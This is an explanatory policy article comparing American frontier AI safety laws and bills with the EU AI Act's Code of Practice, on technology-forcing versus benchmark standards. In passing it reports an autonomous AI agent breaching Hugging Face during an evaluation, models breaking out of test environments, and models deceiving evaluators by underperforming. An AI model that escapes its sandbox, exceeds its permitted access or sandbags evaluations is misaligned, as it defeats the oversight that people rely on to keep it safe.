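# Must frontier AI safety laws force new safety technology, or may they adopt international benchmarks?

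## What does it mean for a safety standard to force technology?

Frontier AI safety laws govern the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Several American laws and bills define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws aim to reduce catastrophic risk, which the American texts define roughly as the risk that a single incident causes mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

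A safety standard is technology-forcing if developers cannot meet it with the techniques now in use and must develop or adopt better ones. A technology-following standard is set at the level that existing products or practices already reach. An easy way to write one is to adopt a benchmark, meaning an outside reference level such as an international standard or accepted industry practice. These terms come from American environmental law, and most of the court decisions that use them concern vehicles and pollution, so applying them to AI is an analogy.

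Legislators faced this choice in practice in 2026. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, describes federal safeguards as still largely voluntary. Events at AI developers added pressure on Congress to act. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to explore government review before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an internal evaluation. Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte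 and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills by early December. They differ on this point. The SAFE AI Act would make models meet safety standards that the government sets, while the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

### Who writes the rules

A safety requirement can sit in a statute, a regulation, a technical standard or a company framework, and different people write each of them.

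Legislatures write statutes, which can give agencies the power to write regulations. Agencies usually publish a draft and take comments before they issue a regulation. A regulation binds companies much as a statute does, but the agency can revise it without a new vote in the legislature. Expert bodies, some private and some intergovernmental, write technical standards, which bind nobody until a law, regulation or contract adopts them. A company framework, called a frontier AI framework in this field, is a developer's own written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models.

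One law can combine these layers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would require large developers to have a framework, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would issue regulations on its minimum contents within 180 days. Each developer would write its own framework and explain how it incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry practices. The developer would also have to comply with its framework, which would give a private document legal force.

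This makes it hard to tell from a statute alone whether a law forces technology. The statute may leave the level for an official to set later in a regulation. Government-set standards under the SAFE AI Act could likewise force technology or follow it, depending on the level the government chooses.

### Forcing and following

A dispute over aircraft emissions provides a clear definition. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets emission standards for aircraft, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) copied its carbon dioxide standard into American law. Several states and environmental groups sued for a stricter standard. They wanted the EPA to consider what feasible technology could achieve, even if nobody was using it yet. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the EPA's rule in *State of California, et al. v. Environmental Protection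 Agency* (2023). It described ICAO's standards as technology-following because they reflect "the performance and technology achieved by existing airplanes". A newly built aircraft had to be fairly efficient compared with the planes already flying, but it did not have to beat them.

A regulator could set a safety standard at the level of what the typical developer does, or of what the best developer does. It could also require a technique that works in a laboratory but that no company has put into a product, or a result that nobody knows how to achieve. The first two levels are technology-following, because some developer already uses the technique, and the last two are technology-forcing. A developer far behind the best would have to change its practice under either kind of standard, so it would notice little difference except that a technology-following standard gives it another developer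 to copy.

A standard that forces technology must also set its deadline far enough ahead for firms to do the work, so the aircraft section of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to allow time for the "development and application" of new technology. Once most firms comply, the standard only describes what they already do, and it must become stricter to keep forcing new technology.

A standard's stringency is how much risk reduction it demands, which is separate from whether it forces technology. Forcing depends on how that demand compares with what firms can already do. Even a modest standard can force technology if nobody has a working method for meeting it, and a severe one may only follow technology that the industry has already developed for its own reasons. Regulators also set a standard's scope and timing, and when the EPA aligned itself with ICAO, it undertook to match those of the international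 standard too.

The distinction between forcing and following technology is often confused with two others. The first is between performance and design standards. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company, such as a maximum rate at which a model gives dangerous answers under a set test. A design standard prescribes the method, such as a filter that screens every answer. Either kind can force technology, though people tend to associate forcing with performance standards because a regulator can set a result without knowing how anyone will achieve it. ICAO's fuel-efficiency requirement is a performance standard that follows technology, while a rule prescribing a device nobody had yet built would be a design standard that forced it.

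The second distinction is between binding and voluntary standards. A binding law does not necessarily require anything new, and companies can voluntarily go beyond their current practice. CSIS compared six American state bills with international and industry frameworks and found that the modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law, while the most demanding failed. By that account, the state laws are binding but largely require what developers were already doing.

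### Floors, ceilings and harmonisation

When several governments regulate the same product, each standard also needs a rule on whether other authorities may set stricter ones. The standard is a floor if they may and a ceiling if they may not. ICAO's standards are a floor. Countries must recognise one another's aircraft certificates if these meet the minimum, but a country may set stricter rules if it notifies ICAO.

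Members of Congress disagree over whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for the states. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have set a ceiling in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and his co-authors compared in December would override stronger state laws.

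Harmonisation means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same, or getting each to accept the others'. A ceiling pushes rules towards sameness, whereas a floor guarantees only a common minimum. Harmonisation does not settle how strict the common rule will be. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports two proposals from a panel in December. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, called for one consistent standard that companies could follow in all fifty states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also saw value in consistency, but he wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Both proposals would harmonise the rules, but possibly at very different levels of strictness.

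### One duty, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping someone build a biological weapon. It could write the developer's duty in at least three ways. The invented examples below show what a developer would have to do as soon as each version took effect.

*A developer shall publish the safeguards it uses to keep its models from assisting in the creation of biological weapons.*

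A company can comply with a disclosure duty without changing its model. If it already trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens the answers with a filter and closes suspicious accounts, it can describe these measures in a document, redact the trade secrets and publish it. The duty can still hurt a company with weak safeguards, because customers, journalists and regulators can see how weak they are. If the law also requires the company to do what it has published, quietly dropping a safeguard becomes an offence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are closest to this kind of duty, since CSIS describes them as requiring developers to disclose basic due diligence measures.

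*A developer shall use safeguards that match widely accepted national, international and industry practice.*

Under this wording, the staff start Monday by comparing the company's safeguards with those in published standards and rivals' frameworks. A leading developer may find no gaps and spend the week on paperwork. A weaker one has engineering to do, but it can buy the missing tools or hire people who have built them elsewhere. Its arguments with the regulator will mostly be about what "widely accepted" means, such as whether a filter used by two of the five largest developers qualifies. The FRONTIER Act's framework duty falls somewhere between this wording and the previous one, since a developer would have to publish how it incorporates accepted practice.

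*From 1 January 2029, a developer shall not release a model if an expert team, given 1,000 hours, can obtain from it substantial help in making a biological weapon.*

If no capable model passes this test today, the company cannot buy a solution from a supplier or copy one from a rival. That premise is plausible. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, named the difficulty of robustly preventing misuse of a released model as one of the main reasons why frontier AI is hard to regulate. The company has to measure how far its models fall short, move researchers and computing power onto the problem, and choose which lines of research to pursue. It also needs a plan in case they fail, such as delaying the release or removing much of the model's knowledge of biology. The regulator has to explain why it chose 1,000 hours over 100 or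 10,000, and what happens if nobody can comply by the deadline.

### Two meanings of "not yet in use"

The phrase "not yet in use" comes up constantly in arguments about forcing, and it can refer to two different things.

Forcing technology can mean requiring a safety technique that nobody uses. The challengers in the aircraft case meant this when they spoke of feasible technology not in current use. For AI, Anderljung and his co-authors suggested in 2023 that developers might have to avoid large jumps in capability between model generations and assess a model's risks before training it. They called such practices nascent and said they needed further development.

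It can also mean a dangerous capability that no model has, or that some model has but its developer has not released. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because these can appear unexpectedly and developers must take many precautions before anyone knows whether they have appeared.

A law can address a future capability without requiring a new safety technique, and vice versa. For example, it might require ordinary, well-understood security for any future model that can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. The 2029 duty above could instead require a new technique against a danger that existing models already pose. These rules face different objections, which need separate answers. Critics can call the first premature because no model has the capability, and the second infeasible because nobody knows how to comply.

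Unreleased models complicate the second meaning because a company may already be using a capability that the public has never seen. Developers use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. The Hugging Face breach began with a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the AI Kill Switch Act, now before the House, could miss such a case because it would cover only systems offered to third parties.

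### The main argument on each side

The argument for forcing technology is that a standard tied to present practice cannot protect the public better than the industry already does, and developers have little reason to pay for better safeguards until a law demands them. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, makes the related complaint that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

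Supporters of shared benchmarks reply that a standard reduces risk only where developers can meet it and other governments will adopt it. The EPA made a similar argument about aircraft. Almost three-quarters of the emissions came from planes that American regulators could not regulate, so the agency judged that a standard other countries also accepted would cut emissions more than a stricter American one. In the same way, a frontier AI law that matched international practice might protect people from models built abroad, which a stricter domestic law could not cover.

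## What do American frontier AI laws and bills require?

The state laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by defining a level of safety for models, but the version introduced in July 2026 does not clearly require developers to reach it.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) treats it as a disclosure law. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a frontier AI framework. According to the official digest, reproduced by the bill-tracking service Plural, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards. The enacted section also lists international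 standards and industry-consensus best practices.

A developer can describe its approach to a standard without adopting the standard. For example, a company could write that its staff had read the guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that publishes voluntary technical standards, and had decided to use NIST's vocabulary but none of its controls. That statement would probably satisfy the clause, because it truthfully describes how the company approaches a national standard. The company also chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards that its framework describes.

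SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives developers some reason to promise little. A developer that promises 500 hours of testing for every model risks a penalty if it stops after 400, while one that promises "appropriate testing" takes on almost no risk.

Some of SB 53's other duties may require new work. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protects employees who report violations. A company without a system for detecting and reporting incidents would have to build one. But these are familiar administrative tasks, and the law sets no level of safety that a model must reach, so SB 53 is a disclosure law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*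 notes that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

### Stricter duties that did not survive

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, critics attacked that bill's mandates as heavy-handed.

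SB 1047's treatment of outside benchmarks also changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The early draft would have required developers to implement "covered guidance", which included NIST guidance and industry best practices. That duty was technology-following but strict, since developers would have had to adopt whatever the guidance contained. The final version only required developers to consider it. Between February 2024 and September 2025, California's demand on developers weakened from implementing outside guidance, to considering it, to describing their approach to it.

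New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards and prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition might have forced the development of new safeguards, depending on how courts read "unreasonable". Courts often judge a risk partly by the precautions available at the time, and on that reading a developer using the best existing safeguards might have avoided liability. But some dangers are so large that release would be unreasonable even with those safeguards, and the developer would then have had to withhold the model until someone invented better ones.

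New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amended law drops the prohibition on release and replaces the duty to use appropriate safeguards with a duty to publish a framework, modelled on California's. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendments also added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Even with that office, the act is a disclosure law, though the version the legislature first passed was closer to a technology-forcing law.

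Other states may follow the same pattern. In 2026, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but Keith reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back.

### Auditors and verifiers

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer kept its promises, which makes the developer's disclosures more reliable. A reviewer can also check whether those promises were good enough, but this requires a standard from outside the developer's own framework.

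The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related state laws. SB 315 requires annual independent audits, which make it harder for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it, but the audit requirement alone does not strengthen a weak framework.

In September 2026 California enacted two more laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for state-approved private bodies to certify models against safety standards. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct.

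Neither proposal started from a safety level fixed in the statute. Rules of conduct can make auditors more honest without setting a required safety level for models. Private certification could force new safety technology, but only if the certifying body demanded more than current practice achieves and developers had a strong reason to seek its approval. If certification is voluntary, a company that dislikes the standard can choose not to seek it.

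### The FRONTIER Act's framework duty

The most detailed federal proposal began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. They then split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) and introduced the main safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives gives bigger companies more duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must also publish a framework, comply with it and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue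 and $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence to assess developers' safety practices.

Section 4(a)(2)(A) requires the framework to include information on how the developer "carries out" incorporating widely accepted national, international and industry approaches to reducing risk. This is somewhat stronger than California's wording, which covers how a developer "approaches" incorporating standards and so leaves room to consider a standard and reject it. A developer that "carries out" incorporation has presumably adopted some accepted practices, so a company that borrowed only NIST's vocabulary would have a weaker defence than in California.

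Even so, the clause is easy to satisfy. The bill does not define "widely accepted" or specify how many practices a developer must adopt. It also does not rank the practices, so a company could choose the less demanding of two accepted methods. At most, the clause requires safeguards that are already in use, because one that nobody yet uses can hardly be widely accepted.

Other parts of the framework leave still more to the developer. The developer sets the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, and decides whether to release the model after reviewing the results. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days of a material change. The annual auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and can recommend ways to improve compliance, but does not assess whether the framework was good enough.

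### The power to set minimum requirements

Under section 3(b), the Under Secretary of Commerce can set minimum requirements that could make the framework duty much stricter. The Under Secretary must review the regulations at least once a year and update them where necessary or appropriate. The regulations must "at a minimum" address every item in section 4(a), so they could presumably address others.

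Section 3(b) of the bill does not require the Under Secretary either to follow accepted practice or to go beyond it. A modest regulation might require each framework to state its danger thresholds and the reasons for them. A stricter one might require each developer to commit, in its framework, to withholding any model that gave expert testers substantial help with a biological weapon. Because developers must comply with their frameworks, the stricter regulation would restrict the models as well as the contents of the frameworks. It would force new safety technology if no existing safeguard could prevent a model from giving that help.

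The sponsors do not seem to have intended such an ambitious use, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the rulemaking power "narrow". Trahan's office also says frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but section 4(a) lists what a framework must satisfy without mentioning the section 3 regulations. Because the civil penalty in section 4 covers violations of that section, a developer could argue that it may ignore a section 3 regulation without paying a fine. The government would reply that Congress would hardly order an official to write minimum requirements that nobody had to meet. The government has the better argument, but a cross-reference in section 4(a) would remove the doubt.

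The yearly review helps keep the minimum requirements current, but an Under Secretary who thought them too burdensome could also use it to relax them.

### A test that weighs benefits against risk

Section 2(1) of the bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. IVOs would apply this test.

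The most natural reading is a comparison of expected values, although the bill prescribes no formula. Let *B* be the model's expected benefits, *p* the probability that it causes a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it does. Mitigation is then acceptable when

*B* > *p* × *L*.

For example, suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The developer would have to bring the chance below 5%.

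This test does not require every worthwhile precaution. In the first case, suppose a new $1 million filter would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. It would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion, but the developer would not have to install it, because the model already passes. A regulator who wanted all cost-effective safeguards would instead compare the cost of each additional safeguard with the risk it removed.

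The test also permits more risk from more useful models. If the expected benefits rose from $50 billion to $200 billion, the model with a 10% chance of catastrophe would pass without new safeguards. Some people would accept that result, since society tolerates the risks of medicines and power stations for their benefits. It is harder to accept if the people who bear the risk do not benefit. The definition does not specify whether a developer's profits count as benefits or how to compare deaths with money.

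Even so, this part of the bill could force new safety technology, because passing depends on the model's benefits and risks. If no existing safeguard brought the risk below the benefits, every developer would fail, even one that matched the industry leader's safeguards.

In practice, *p* is hard to estimate because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. In the example, an assessor who estimated a 1% chance would pass the model, and one who estimated 10% would fail it.

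### Does a verifier's finding bind the developer?

Under Section 5, an organisation applying for an IVO licence proposes the tests, metrics and methods it will use and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models assessed reach acceptable levels of mitigation. In practice, private plans approved by a government official would therefore define the bill's safety standard.

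An IVO would have some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the IVO has verified fall short, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But an IVO would also have some reason to be lenient, because developers choose and hire their own IVOs. The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the possible loss of a licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

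If an IVO decides that a very large developer's safeguards are inadequate, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with the corrective actions it considers necessary. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do to implement them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

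Section 5 does not expressly require developers to take the recommended actions. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million a day if a developer fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a reporting step or misrepresents the facts in its response. Failing to reach an acceptable level of mitigation is not a listed violation.

On balance, an IVO's finding of inadequacy does not itself bind the developer, though two provisions give some support to the opposite reading. Section 5(b) refers in passing to "corrective action obligations", and section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to make rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". But only IVOs hold licences, and section 3(c) is about licensing and overseeing them, so the mandatory correction may be the IVO's. The licensing provisions also cover a developer's failure to implement a recommendation,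 and the consequence they address is whether the IVO keeps its licence. The Under Secretary might try to make some corrections compulsory by regulation, though a developer could challenge the authority to do so.

An adverse finding would still pressure a company. Customers and investors could read the redacted report, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the company had acted. A company that falsely claimed to have fixed a problem would risk a fine. The government could compel a company to act only if the shortfall posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO would then have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order restricting the model.

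That leaves a wide range of serious but less urgent failings that the government could publicise but might not be able to correct. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also supported the bill but wanted Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to reactions published by Capitol Releases.

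A very large developer could close the gap by promising in its framework to follow its IVO's recommendations, though the bill does not require that promise. Breaking the promise would be a violation because section 4 requires compliance with the framework.

### The revision of November 2026

Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a revised bill on 19 November and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. The text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

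The revision would let stricter state laws stand and expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI does much of the work of creating its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays these details from Politico and adds that Obernolte had not yet agreed to them. None of the reported changes would make an IVO's finding binding.

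The original bill has made little progress. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which may help Trahan's version if she goes ahead without Obernolte.

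### Disclosure or adequacy?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, criticises disclosure laws for letting a developer do almost nothing. This is largely true of SB 53. A company could publish a short framework with high danger thresholds and vague safeguards, follow it and avoid any penalty. Any further pressure depends on whether customers, investors and journalists notice weak frameworks and punish the companies that publish them.

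Disclosure also depends on outsiders being able to trust what a company publishes, and employees are often the first to know when practice departs from the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, however, that employees, like any member of the public, could send a confidential incident report to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect them from being fired. The June discussion draft had included whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

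Defenders of disclosure, including the Reason Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, reply that fixed technical rules would soon be obsolete. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". If a statute required a particular filter in 2026, developers could have to keep using it after attackers had learned to defeat it, and Congress might take years to change the law.

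The obsolescence argument is a good one against fixing specific safeguards in a statute. It is much weaker against fixing the level of safety they must achieve, and it gives little reason to leave that level to the developer. A rule that a model must not give expert testers substantial help with a biological weapon would still make sense after every current safeguard had become outdated. The FRONTIER Act's test sets a required result of this kind. Freedman concludes that government should license competing verifiers to judge adequacy by methods they can keep improving. He does not conclude that developers should set the required level of safety themselves.

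The difficulty of measuring risk is a better argument for disclosure. If competent assessors can differ tenfold about the chance of a catastrophe, a binding adequacy test would make a company's right to release a model depend heavily on which assessor it hired. Published test results and incident reports could help experts improve their estimates before the law relies on them. In the meantime, however, the public remains exposed to inadequate safeguards, and with catastrophic risks there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

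The FRONTIER Act could produce evidence on this point because it would allow the Under Secretary to order additional assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If different IVOs examined the same developer and usually agreed, Congress would have a stronger case for making their findings binding. If they often disagreed, that would suggest the test was not yet reliable enough to use in deciding whether a company may release a model.

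| Text | Status | What it requires of safeguards | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early draft (California) | Changed during passage in 2024 | Implement outside guidance | Technology-following |
| SB 1047, final bill | Vetoed in September 2024 | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Potentially technology-forcing |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Disclosure |
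| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (New York) | Replaced by amendments | Appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Potentially technology-forcing |
| RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Disclosure |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audits | Disclosure with outside checking |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | Began as a scheme for private certification | Depends on the certifier's standard |
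| AB 1405 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | Began as a scheme for enrolling AI auditors | Concerns auditors more than safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(a)(2)(A) | Pending in the House | Explain how the framework incorporates accepted practices | Disclosure; at most technology-following |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3(b) | Pending in the House | Meet minimum framework requirements set by regulation | Depends on the regulation |
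| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Pending in the House | Undergo assessment of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Potentially technology-forcing test, but findings not expressly binding |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | Full text unreleased by 29 November | More incident reporting; disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement | Additions are disclosure with outside checking |

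## How does EU law set the standard for frontier models?

The American state laws mostly hold developers to rules the developers write themselves. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks from those models, and it gives the European Commission power to enforce that duty. The Act does not set a limit on the remaining risk. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail and ties many duties to the "state of the art", meaning the best methods available at a given time.

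### The duties in Article 55

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include attacking the model to find its weaknesses. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

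The words "state of the art" apply only to the evaluation duty. The law doesn't state a level for the duty to mitigate, so a developer could test a model with the best available methods and still disagree with the Commission about how safe the model has to be.

### Ways to show compliance

Most large developers rely on the Code of Practice. Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for organising such codes. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it in July 2025.

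A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter first tells the Commission that it has a model in this class, or soon will. It must finalize a written framework for managing the risks within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It then identifies the model's risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It normally gives the AI Office a full report by the day of release.

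*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which should give signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

A harmonised standard, which a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would give developers stronger protection than a code. Under Article 40, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, but only with the duties the standard covers. A regulator would then have to show that the developer had broken the law despite following the standard. The Act treats codes as a stopgap. *Article 53*, which sets the basic duties for all general-purpose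 models, lets developers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published".

Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own rules, called "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. It may do so only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. A developer that doesn't follow a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

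A developer can also reject the Code and any standards. Article 55 then requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not define "adequate". Since the Commission has already accepted the Code, it will probably compare those means with the Code, and a company that does much less will have to explain why that is adequate.

### What the Code means by "state of the art"

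*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a test that reveals dangerous abilities existing tests miss, and another laboratory reproduces the result, but no AI company uses the test. A duty to use the state of the art would probably require companies to adopt it, while a duty to follow best practice would not, because developers have not accepted the test. Under a state-of-the-art duty, the industry therefore cannot keep the standard low simply by declining to adopt better methods.

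The Code applies the demanding "state-of-the-art" standard mainly to how developers measure and manage risk. Developers must have a state-of-the-art written framework and use state-of-the-art methods for evaluating models, modelling how harm could occur, estimating its likelihood, and checking whether safeguards work. Evaluators must also use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deceives them by underperforming.

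The wording on the safeguards themselves is looser. Developers must use "appropriate" safety mitigations, which must be robust enough to withstand attempts to get around them. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An introductory recital narrows this freedom by providing that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state-of-the-art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Few developers could conclusively rule out the misuse of a very capable model, so the recital pushes safeguards towards the state of the art too, although recitals only guide interpretation and are not commitments.

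The wording leaves open who decides what the state of the art is. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that outside experts as well as developers should be able to establish it, through peer review or independent reproduction. The AI Office would assess their claims and keep a register of current methods. A method would count only if it is available, proportionate and verifiable, where "available" means that developers could feasibly adopt it now. The state of the art could therefore include a technique that no company uses, but not one that hasn't been invented yet.

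A register would help developers as well as regulators. Without one, a company might not learn that its tests were out of date until the AI Office objected, and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a new paper had changed their legal duties.

### Safety innovation

The Code encourages developers to invent better safeguards but does not require them to. Another recital says the chapter should encourage companies to advance the state of the art, and singles out precise methods that remove a danger while keeping useful abilities, such as blocking help with biological weapons without making a model worse at medicine. It also says that a more efficient method with equal or better results should count as an advance.

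None of the chapter's ten commitments sets a research budget or a deadline for developers to have a new technique. The list of possible mitigations includes methods that would give strong mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour. These methods are still largely a research goal for the most capable models, but the listed mitigations are examples, and developers may choose others.

Companies still have some legal freedom to innovate. A company can replace a safeguard with a better one if it keeps a record of why it relied on the new method and can show that record to the AI Office.

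### Pointing to a comparable model

The Code sometimes lets a developer do less work by comparing a new model with an older one, called a "safe reference model". The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it raises no materially different danger, scores no higher on relevant quick tests (small differences aside) and has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

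For example, a company might release a smaller version of last year's flagship model. If the new version qualifies, the company doesn't have to hire outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report. It must still decide that the risks are acceptable before it releases the model.

A company can seldom use a rival's model for this purpose. It must know enough about the reference model to carry out the full risk assessment on it, and it must have access to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Rivals keep those secret unless they publish the model for download. The Code also does not let a developer release a model with unacceptable risks on the grounds that an equally dangerous one is already on sale.

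Models released before the Code's publication can serve as references without having gone through its assessment, as long as there is no other good reason to think their risks unacceptable. The Code thus takes some of the models already on the market in 2025 as its starting point.

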